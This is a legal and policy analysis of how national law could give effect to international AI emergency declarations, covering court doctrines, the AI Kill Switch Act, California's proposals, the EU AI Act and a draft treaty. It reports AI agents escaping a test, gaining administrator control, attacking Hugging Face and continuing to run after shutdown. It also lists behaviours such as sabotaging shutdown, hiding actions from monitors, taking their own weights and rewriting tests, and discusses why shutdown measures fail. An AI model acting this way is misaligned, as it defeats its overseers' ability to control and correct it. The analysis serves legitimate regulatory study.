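The nondelegation doctrine has not revived. In June 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* to uphold a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company estimates what the fund will need, and the commission uses those estimates to set what carriers must pay. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concluded that the Court's interest in a stricter doctrine seemed to be fading, probably because other doctrines now serve the same purpose.

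The part of the ruling about the private company is the closest guide to domestic confirmation. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld one under which coal companies proposed prices and a government agency accepted, rejected or changed them. The 2025 majority made the same distinction. A private party may advise the government if its advice cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given", and the government does not have to prove that it often rejects the advice.

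An international body is not a private company, so this is only an analogy. But the 1936 objection, that the people making the rules had interests opposed to those of the people bound by them, applies rather well to a body that includes rival states. The remedy would be the same, a domestic official who can refuse.

The case also shows a limit to confirmation by silence. Under the commission's rules, its published rate counts as approved if the commission makes no change within 14 days. The Court accepted this because the commission had already reviewed the figures and set the rate before the 14 days began. A clause that treated an AI declaration as confirmed unless the president objected within 48 hours would lack that earlier review, so the precedent would support it less strongly.

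In a separate opinion, Justice Kavanaugh attributed the Court's tolerance of delegation partly to the president's control over the officials who use the delegated power, and he doubted delegations to agencies that the president does not control. He would presumably doubt a delegation to an international body more. The power to pause the whole AI industry is also wide, and Notice & Comment highlights his point that the wider the power, the less discretion the Court will accept.

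In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency statute did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The statute let him "regulate" imports, among other powers, once he had declared an emergency over a foreign threat, but six justices found that this did not include taxing them. Chief Justice Roberts and two others in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for measures of vast economic importance. Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine and repeated an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 Act are still in effect, including the first, over the Iranian hostage crisis.

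A president who tried to stop training runs under a general power to regulate transactions would risk losing for the same reasons. A trigger clause that expressly names a compute pause avoids this problem, so the case is a reason to pass one in advance. Roberts noted that when Congress did delegate tariff powers, it capped their size or duration. One such statute caps tariffs at 15% and 150 days. The 30-day limit in the sample clauses would help in the same way.

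Justice Thomas dissented, but his theory could be a bigger obstacle to an AI clause than the majority's. He thinks Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign trade but may never delegate, even explicitly, the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. On that view, Congress could leave limits on foreign customers' access to American models largely to others, but an order to switch off a company's own chips in Texas would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

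### Ahmed and Kadi

Britain has no comparable doctrine, because Parliament can make any law and courts cannot strike down an Act, though they can strike down what ministers do under one. In *HM Treasury v Ahmed* (2010), five men challenged the freezing of their assets under two ministerial orders. The government had made both under the United Nations Act 1946, which allowed any measure "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council decisions.

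The new Supreme Court quashed the first order because it went further than the UN had asked. The resolution covered people who commit or attempt terrorism, whereas the Treasury had frozen the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of doing so. The second order applied automatically to everyone on the UN's al-Qaida list. The Court quashed that part because the people listed had no effective way to challenge their listing before a judge. It held that general words in a 1946 statute did not entitle ministers to take away such a basic right, and that Parliament had to say so explicitly if it wanted that result.

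Parliament passed an emergency Act within two weeks that restored the freezes under the first order. The current sanctions law reflects the same lesson by referring explicitly to the UN's list.

The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Kadi* (2008), although it had a constitution-like treaty to rely on. In 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a sanctions list, and an EU regulation copied the listing. Nobody told him why. A lower court held that it had very little power to review a measure that merely carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed, saying that it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN's decision, and that no international agreement could override the EU's basic principles. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and a Swedish foundation because the regulation breached their rights to be heard and to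 judicial review, and Kadi's right to property. It left the asset freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the mistakes.

The Court accepted that the EU did not have to warn people before freezing their money, since a warning would have let them move it. But it required the EU to give them reasons and a hearing afterwards. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again. He won again, with the final ruling in July 2013, nine months after the UN had removed him from its list.

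Both cases depended on the measures naming individuals. A pause on all training runs above a certain size names nobody, so no company could complain of being wrongly listed. But if a declaration named one laboratory's model on the basis of secret evidence from a foreign intelligence service, the EU or British authority enforcing an access restriction might have nothing it could show a judge, and *Kadi* suggests that courts would then eventually strike down the restriction.

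EU law also bars the EU's institutions from giving outside bodies wide discretion over policy, a rule set by the 1958 *Meroni* case. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this rule in 2014, when it rejected Britain's challenge to the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (bets on falling prices) in an emergency. It accepted the power because the law set precise conditions, the bans were temporary and courts could review them. However, the ruling concerned an EU agency, which a global AI body would not be.

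### References and transfers in Germany

German lawyers distinguish static references, which adopt another text as it stands on a given date, from dynamic references, which adopt it as others may later amend it. Static references raise no constitutional problem, since parliament can read what it is adopting. Dynamic references can be lawful, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1983, in a case about miners' benefits, that the state may not give third parties unlimited power to make rules for citizens over whom they have no democratic mandate. The more a rule intrudes on basic rights, the more of it parliament must write itself. When parliament delegates rule-making to ministers, it must also specify the content, purpose and extent of the power.

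Criminal penalties face a stricter test. In 2016 the court struck down a penal clause in a beef-labelling law because readers could not tell from the statute what was punishable. The law referred to EU rules and let a ministry decide which breaches were crimes. The court has since upheld a similar clause in food law, so such clauses are not always invalid. An AI law that threatened prison for breaking a compute pause would still be safer if it defined the offence itself and let the international body decide only when the offence applies.

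Germany has a recent precedent for automatic activation, though with a domestic trigger. In April 2021 the Bundestag passed the "federal emergency brake" against Covid-19. Night curfews and limits on private meetings applied in any district, without an official decision, once its seven-day total of new infections had exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents for three consecutive days. The Constitutional Court upheld these measures that November. The Bundestag had written the restrictions in detail and limited them to about ten weeks, and a federal institute supplied the infection figures. An AI emergency declaration would instead depend on the judgement of an international body.

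The Basic Law allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers by statute to international organisations under Article 24, and Article 23 covers the EU. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court held that such transfers must be limited and foreseeable and must leave the Bundestag with substantial powers of its own. An international body would need such a transfer to order German companies to stop itself. Under the sample clauses the order comes from the German statute, so Article 24 is probably not needed, but opponents would argue that the automatic clause is in effect a transfer. They could also point out that the drafters of Article 80a(3) thought a constitutional amendment was necessary for alliance decisions.

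### The sovereignty objection and the power to repeal

These doctrines reflect the objection that a country's voters cannot remove the members of an international board. The usual reply is that the legislature loses nothing, because it chose the trigger and can repeal the clause whenever it wants.

American and British history support the view that a legislature can later override or end its commitment to follow an international body's decisions. In 1971 Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), in breach of UN sanctions that the United States had voted for. When opponents sued, the courts held that Congress could set a treaty aside. Britain gave direct effect to European law, including future European law, for almost half a century, then repealed the statute that did so.

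Congress's power to repeal the clause cannot be enough to make the delegation lawful, because then no delegation could ever be unlawful. Congress could also have repealed the two statutory provisions that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. Repeal is also slow. Britain took three and a half years after its referendum to leave the EU, and a compute pause might last a month. In the United States the president can veto a repeal, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to undo a clause that passed by a simple majority.

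A better reply is that the legislature has decided everything except when the powers activate. This is true of the automatic clause but not of an open-ended duty to obey the international body. The reply also weakens as the declaration depends more on judgement.

The D.C. Circuit cited two American law professors on the constitutional debate. Julian Ku (2000) saw international delegations as a danger to the separation of powers and wanted courts to deny them direct domestic effect unless Congress acted. Edward Swaine (2004) was more sympathetic, partly because an international body spreads power among many states, and the separation of powers exists to stop any one domestic branch from gathering too much of it. Swaine's point supports using an international declaration as an additional check on the president, but gives little support to one that replaces the president's judgement.

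Von Bogdandy and Villarreal (2020), in *Die Weltgesundheitsorganisation in der COVID-19 Pandemie*, treat the WHO's emergency declarations as an exercise of public authority, not only as facts, because many national instruments require authorities to act on them. The declarations themselves create no new duties for states. The instruments they cite are mostly preparedness plans and official guidance, and the health statutes described above leave more choice. They add that the WHO's authority depends on states recognizing it. In 2003 its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, declared an emergency over SARS without any express power to do so. China and Canada objected, but the speed of her decision was clearly useful, and in 2005 the member states gave her successors the power.

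This seems right, so a body whose declaration can shut down data centres should give reasons, publish its procedure and hear those affected, whether or not its decision formally binds anyone. Courts in Britain and the EU would look for the same things if they had to judge the domestic measure.

### How the two clauses would probably fare

No court has ruled on a clause like either of these, so the verdicts below are estimates. They assume that the clause is in a statute and that companies can go to court after the pause begins.

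| System | Automatic clause | Confirmation clause |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Doubtful | Probably valid |
| United Kingdom | Valid in an Act of Parliament | Valid |
| European Union | Uncertain, perhaps valid if short and precise | Probably valid |
| Germany | Doubtful | Probably valid |

In the United States, even judges who want a stricter nondelegation doctrine should accept the confirmation clause. Justice Gorsuch, one of those judges, wrote in a 2019 dissent that Congress may make a rule on private conduct depend on fact-finding by the executive. The president's confirmation would be such fact-finding, as long as the statute specifies what he must find. *The Brig Aurora* and the Lacey Act cases support the automatic clause, but a court that shared the D.C. Circuit's concerns could avoid the constitutional problem by interpreting the statute to require a presidential decision. The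 clause would then survive, but activation would have to wait for the president.

British courts could not strike down either clause. They could declare it incompatible with human rights law, which would leave it in force but put pressure on Parliament to change it. They could, however, strike down an automatic pause that ministers created by order under an older, general power. The government lost *Ahmed* because it had relied on such a power.

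For the EU and Germany, the main difficulty with the automatic clause is proportionality, the requirement that a measure be no harsher than its purpose demands. The Bundestag could weigh the Covid emergency brake against the danger itself because it had a year's experience of the disease. A legislature that passes an AI clause in 2027 cannot know what kind of emergency will activate it in 2029, and an international body would not weigh the pause against the danger for Germany in particular. Requiring domestic confirmation allows that judgement to be made once the emergency is known. In all four systems, an automatic reporting duty is milder and would be constitutionally much safer than an automatic pause.

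## AI emergency powers proposed in national law, and what sets them off

No AI bill appears to contain either the automatic or the confirmation sample clause. Lawmakers proposed several emergency powers over AI in 2026, and in August the European Commission gained powers to enforce EU rules on the most capable models. In every case, an authority of the country, state or bloc decides for itself whether the danger is great enough to use the power.

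### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to keep a working way to switch off their AI systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it.

The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations if the chips run at full speed. As cloud prices fall, $100 million buys more computing, so larger systems would fall outside the bill. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and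 every year after that.

The bill covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an interface or hosted service, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Read literally, the revenue test excludes a developer's newest model, which earned nothing last year and is probably its most capable. Rep. Ted Lieu has also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website.

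The secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary has to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event count, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
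- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

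Only the event defined by casualty and damage figures requires any harm. The clause on unintended goals is so broad that a secretary could apply it when an AI agent makes a software test pass by rewriting the test, as agents sometimes do. The main limit is that an order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Under the bill, the department must consider requiring companies to prepare graduated measures to use when there is evidence of a "credible risk", but the secretary could not order anything on that evidence alone. If an international body declared an emergency before an incident had happened, the American government could not yet act under the bill.

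An order may require the company to stop the system from processing requests, shut it down completely, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It may also require milder steps, such as slowing the system, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. According to Anadolu, the company would carry out the order itself, since the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers.

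The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department checks this through audits or inspections, and the secretary reports to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. After a hearing, a company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

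The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that fails to persuade the secretary or the court could stay shut down indefinitely.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will be in the House leadership. President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic bills, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that he may reconsider on AI because the subject has bipartisan support.

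### Whether the Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack

The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. Whoever wrote the bill's definitions therefore cannot have had the attack in mind, and the definitions fit it badly. Press coverage treated the bill as a response to the attack, and its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role.

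The attack began in a structured test, and both Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast note that the emergency power generally does not cover behaviour during such tests. Government lawyers could have argued that this exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs before they reached Hugging Face. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define, so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was one test.

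Some exclusion is sensible, because a laboratory that provokes bad behaviour to study it should not face a shutdown when that behaviour occurs. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would protect this research, and the law would still cover an escape.

Another gap is that a model no outside customer can use does not make its developer a covered company, however dangerous the model is. According to Anadolu, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model still in internal testing.

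### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan also introduced in July, would create a power that could be used earlier. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

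This power is closer to a compute pause than anything in the Kill Switch Act, because it covers AI development as well as products on sale. It is also harder to apply. Investigators can, at least in principle, establish whether a system concealed its actions, but experts may disagree about whether a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. Their findings would presumably supply much of the evidence.

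The bill's supporters disagree about how far it should limit state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws offering more protection, but the bill text was still not out a week later. Lieu opposes any federal law that prevents states from going further, and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

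Several other proposals have attracted attention as "kill switches" or bans, but they would not create a government emergency power:

- Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut their systems down. The Senate blocked it in September, Giella reports.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for identifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents.
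- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence", which would apply without any emergency.

Bill Gates has argued that policymakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist a shutdown. The July events partly contradict this, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, although OpenAI could still stop them. The emergency powers require monitoring anyway, because a secretary cannot act on an incident that nobody has noticed.

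### California

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, required the state's Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on possible changes to AI safety law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable ones, with an independent organisation checking regularly that it works. Detailed recommendations followed within two months of the order.

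Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Companies would have to act first in an emergency. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would also need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

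The state would also have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That limit could apply before any emergency.

The proposal on reporting may matter more than the shutdown power. Developers now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the recommendations would cut this to 48 hours. Newsom had also asked the agency to consider broadening the definition of a critical safety incident to include developers losing control of a model. OpenAI's responders traced the agents' message board to the ExploitGym test on 27 June. If that discovery had been legally reportable, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and a 48-hour deadline on 29 June, almost two weeks before the attack began.

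Another recommendation is that California's safety standards refer to national and international ones. This is much weaker than a trigger clause, because it would shape what companies do in normal times and would not activate emergency powers. Still, it is the closest any of these American proposals comes to relying on an outside body.

All of this needs legislation. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. The independent checks will take longer, because the state has until 1 May 2027 just to publish the criteria for the organisations that would carry them out.

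### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, already in force, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Act's strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

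The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it may then ask the provider to reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

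These are ordinary market supervision powers, so the Commission can use them without declaring an emergency. That makes them easier to start using than the American ones would be, but they would probably be slower to take effect, because the Act sets no deadline for an evaluation and the Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider. Withdrawing a model from sale also does not stop its developer from training the next one.

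A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Like an international declaration, the alert comes from outside the Commission. It doesn't bind the Commission, which decides whether to investigate and can also do so without an alert. Under current law, the Commission could therefore open an evaluation the day after an international AI declaration, but it would still have to suspect a systemic risk in the EU.

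### Britain and China

In Britain the debate has centred on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would extend cyber security regulation to large data centres. It would also let the technology secretary direct regulated firms to take specific steps when a compromised computer system, or the threat of one, endangers national security.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel in the Commons and the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones in the Lords each proposed an amendment to add emergency powers over AI. The government argued, among other things, that the powers would not reach AI systems abroad. Both amendments had failed by the end of September 2026. The technology secretary's general power might still cover an AI agent that attacks a British network, but it would be a poor fit for a dangerous model that has not attacked anyone.

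China addresses AI emergencies through general emergency planning. Its revised national emergency response plan of February 2025 mentions AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan assigns tasks to authorities but does not appear to create a shutdown power specific to AI.

Chinese authorities have little need for a dedicated AI emergency power. Under the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions to deal with a major public security incident. Regulators also have broad influence over what AI companies may offer. If China agreed to follow an international declaration, its leadership would probably not need new powers, so acting on the declaration would depend on a political decision. Other governments would find it harder to tell whether China had acted, because a statute with a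 public trigger is easier to check than an internal instruction.

### Who makes the finding

The table includes the British and Chinese general powers because neither country has an equivalent for AI alone.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What sets the power off |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Homeland security secretary | One of four kinds of incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Commerce secretary | A company's actions present an imminent catastrophic risk |
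| California's recommendations | State officials | Strong evidence of a coming catastrophe or loss of control, and the company refuses to act |
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission | An evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk in the EU |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK), as introduced | Technology secretary | A compromised or threatened computer system endangers national security |
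| Cybersecurity Law (China) | State Council | A major public security incident |

None of these powers requires an international declaration, and a declaration alone would not trigger any of them, but officials could use one as evidence. It would help most under the FRONTIER Act, where the commerce secretary has to show that a catastrophe is imminent and could cite an international body that had reached the same conclusion. A declaration of general danger would help least under the Kill Switch Act, because the homeland security secretary would still need to find an incident involving a covered system.

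Relying on national findings is a bigger problem for AI laws than for health laws, because governments rarely benefit from a virus. The governments of the United States and China would each have to judge whether there was an emergency at their own country's most valuable firms, and they hope to gain a great deal from the companies they would have to shut down.

### The draft treaty and its duties to legislate

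One published text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, starts from an international body. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. The annotations describe the draft as illustrative and its numbers as guesses.

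The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency and, like the institute's own draft agreement, ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size costs about $560,000 at the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, far below the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. Governments would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to the agency before the runs start.

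Since the ban is permanent, the draft has no need of an emergency declaration and does not provide for one. It does give the agency three powers that could have a similar effect:

- The agency's Director-General may change the limits immediately, including the training limit, if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.
- If monitoring of a permitted run reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the agency can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs until it considers them safe.
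- If the agency cannot verify that certain AI hardware is free of prohibited work, the hardware must stay switched off.

The 15-member Executive Council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. If the Council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. With the minimum attendance of ten, six votes could keep an emergency limit in place against the wishes of both Washington and Beijing. This would stop either government from blocking a declaration, but it also gives both a strong reason to refuse to sign.

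The draft's duties to legislate are broad but mostly implicit. Parties must "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence and ban training above the limits, including by companies. Most states could do this only by statute. Parties must also protect whistleblowers and bar enforcement of secrecy agreements that would silence them. Only the article on penalties for restricted research, such as work on better training methods, expressly requires parties to enact or amend statutes. Each party would need a domestic agency to impose those penalties.

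The treaty does not require a trigger clause, but it would hardly work without something like one. An emergency change takes effect at once and may lapse after 30 days, before most parliaments could pass a law to implement it. National statutes would therefore have to refer to the limits "as the agency may change them", the method Britain uses for UN sanctions lists. In Germany such a law would be subject to constitutional limits on dynamic references, and in the United States a statute is even more necessary because of *Medellín*.

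A state that failed to pass these laws would also risk attack, because the draft lets parties, as a last resort, sabotage or attack AI facilities where there is credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, along with equipment such as advanced chipmaking machines. It could either transfer them to agency-approved control outside its territory or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face an attack on the same grounds.

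The annotations also argue against standby powers. They acknowledge that governments may prefer to keep the option of a later shutdown without stopping AI research yet, but advise against it because, in their view, the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Anyone who accepts that should want a ban now, because a law that waits for a declaration assumes that the warning will come in time. The July incident gives some support to both sides, since there were warning signs two weeks before the break-in but OpenAI did not recognise what they meant.

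### Adding an international trigger to the Kill Switch Act

Adding a clause to the American bill would be quicker than negotiating such a treaty, but the bill's definition of a covered incident, in subsection (g)(5), would be a poor place for it. The same definition governs the duty to report. If Congress listed an international AI declaration there as a fifth kind of event, companies would have 15 days to report the declaration to the department, which would already know about it. The definition also covers events that happen outside testing, a condition that makes no sense for a decision by an international body.

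It would be cleaner to leave the definition alone and add a separate ground to the emergency power in subsection (c)(1). A possible wording is:

*If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, or that [the named body] has declared an AI emergency that endangers the United States, the Secretary may order any covered entity to take proportionate action.*

This is a confirmation clause because the secretary must still find a danger to the country. The word "any" also changes the bill, which currently allows orders only to the company "at issue". A declaration about a danger common to several developers might not name a company.

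Four other parts of the bill would need attention:

- **Training.** The listed actions concern a system in use, such as stopping it from answering requests. A compute pause would need an express power to halt training, especially as the Supreme Court now wants clear words from Congress for measures of great economic importance.
- **Coverage.** Companies with unreleased models, and data centre operators who develop no models themselves, would have to come under the emergency power even if they fail the tests for customers and revenue.
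- **Proportionality.** The bill measures an order against the incident that prompted it. After a declaration there may be no incident, so the secretary would have to weigh the order against the danger the body had described.
- **Duration.** An order with no expiry date is tolerable when it concerns one company's malfunctioning system, but much less so when it could stop a whole industry.

Congress would also have to decide what to name in the brackets. If it named a treaty body that does not exist yet, the added words would have no effect until states created that body. It could instead name a joint declaration by the United States and China, which could exist sooner if the two governments agreed on a procedure. In that case, the president would have consented to the declaration before the secretary confirmed it, much as a German government consents to an alliance decision under Article 80a(3).

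## What a compute pause, an access restriction or a reporting duty can reach

A homeland security secretary who had confirmed an international declaration would still need to send an order to someone able to carry it out. An order to pause compute would go mainly to the companies that own the chips, and an access restriction would go to the developer that runs the model. A reporting duty could apply to almost any company with useful records.

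### Stopping training runs

A compute pause is best directed at chip owners because there are few of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An order to only the leading developers would cover much less because, according to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably goes to other users.

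A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents, but it doesn't always know what the customer does with them. A workable order would therefore apply to both the developer and the cloud company. The developer knows which of its jobs are training runs above the size set in the statute, and the cloud company can confirm that its chips have stopped running them.

Customer records of this kind are starting to exist. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that exporters need a licence to supply chips to any such data centre that offers Chinese customers more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The department treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as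 a possible violator. Existing providers have 90 days to get licences, which is far too slow for an emergency, but the customer lists would be ready for a later one.

In the first hours, the developer would save the state of each covered run, stop it and report the time. The owner would check that none of its large customers had carried on. Stopping every run can be hard even for a willing developer. OpenAI knew its own systems and wanted to stop them, but on 29 July, days after stopping the main model, it found another version still running.

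Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can turn them off. OpenAI has since set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An operator is ready for a pause if it has such procedures, tests them, and keeps someone on call who may use them without asking the board. With these in place, OpenAI might have stopped the main model several days sooner after its discovery on July 20.

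An inspector who can read an operator's job records can easily check a pause. Without that access, the best evidence is electricity use, which operators rarely publish. Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) reports that researchers who studied 403 large American data centres had to work from satellite images, floor area and maximum permitted energy use. The result was a rough annual figure, which can't show whether a run stopped last night. The utility's meter would be better evidence, and a pause law should let the authority read it. But if the law pauses only training, an operator could legally switch the same chips to answering customers' requests, and its electricity use might hardly change.

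At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, idling 100,000 H100s for 30 days would cost about $144 million. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria put American compute in October 2026 at more than 30 million H100 equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its performance. Idling all of it for the same period would cost about $43 billion. A pause on only large training runs would cost much less, since owners could rent the chips out for other work, and most of the loss would fall on developers whose next model came out late. Lifting the pause is technically simple because a saved run can resume.

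### Cutting the power

If a company cannot or will not stop, the government might try to cut its electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American authorities could cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They see the courts as the realistic route to a compulsory shutdown, and a grid cut as a weak backstop at best.

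They treat it as the last of six possible responses, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Response | Who acts | Why it may not work |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Network disconnection, cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the accounts |
| Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
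| Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling or out of reach, and a court order takes time |
| Compulsory network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | Many private firms have to act, under untested or ill-suited laws |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the hardware is abroad |

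The authors' main example is a moderately dangerous AI agent that has already broken into hospitals and utilities. A mid-sized firm built it on a licensed model and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The licence gives the model's original developer no control over the firm's version. In a case like this, the authorities might find the building and still have no quick legal way to turn the agent off. The authors are less interested in a civilisational emergency, in which officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles.

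According to the paper, a power order could fail for five reasons, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, legal and institutional uncertainties, and on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, also ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, a personal newsletter that cites the state's environmental regulator. Some new campuses will barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) mentions 12 projects that rely mainly on their own generation, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity.

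Texas already has a power-cutting rule, but it would not work for a compute pause. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) reports that in May regulators approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on condition that it can cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator. Switching to backup power helps the grid but leaves every chip running. The 30-minute deadline is still worth copying if the duty applies to the computers rather than the grid connection.

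The Brown paper is a good reason not to rely on electricity controls, but a weaker one against compute pauses in general. It concerns models in use, which need far less compute than training does, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. A pause on large training runs is easier to enforce because the sites are few and huge, and their owners have a business to protect and expect to be running again within weeks.

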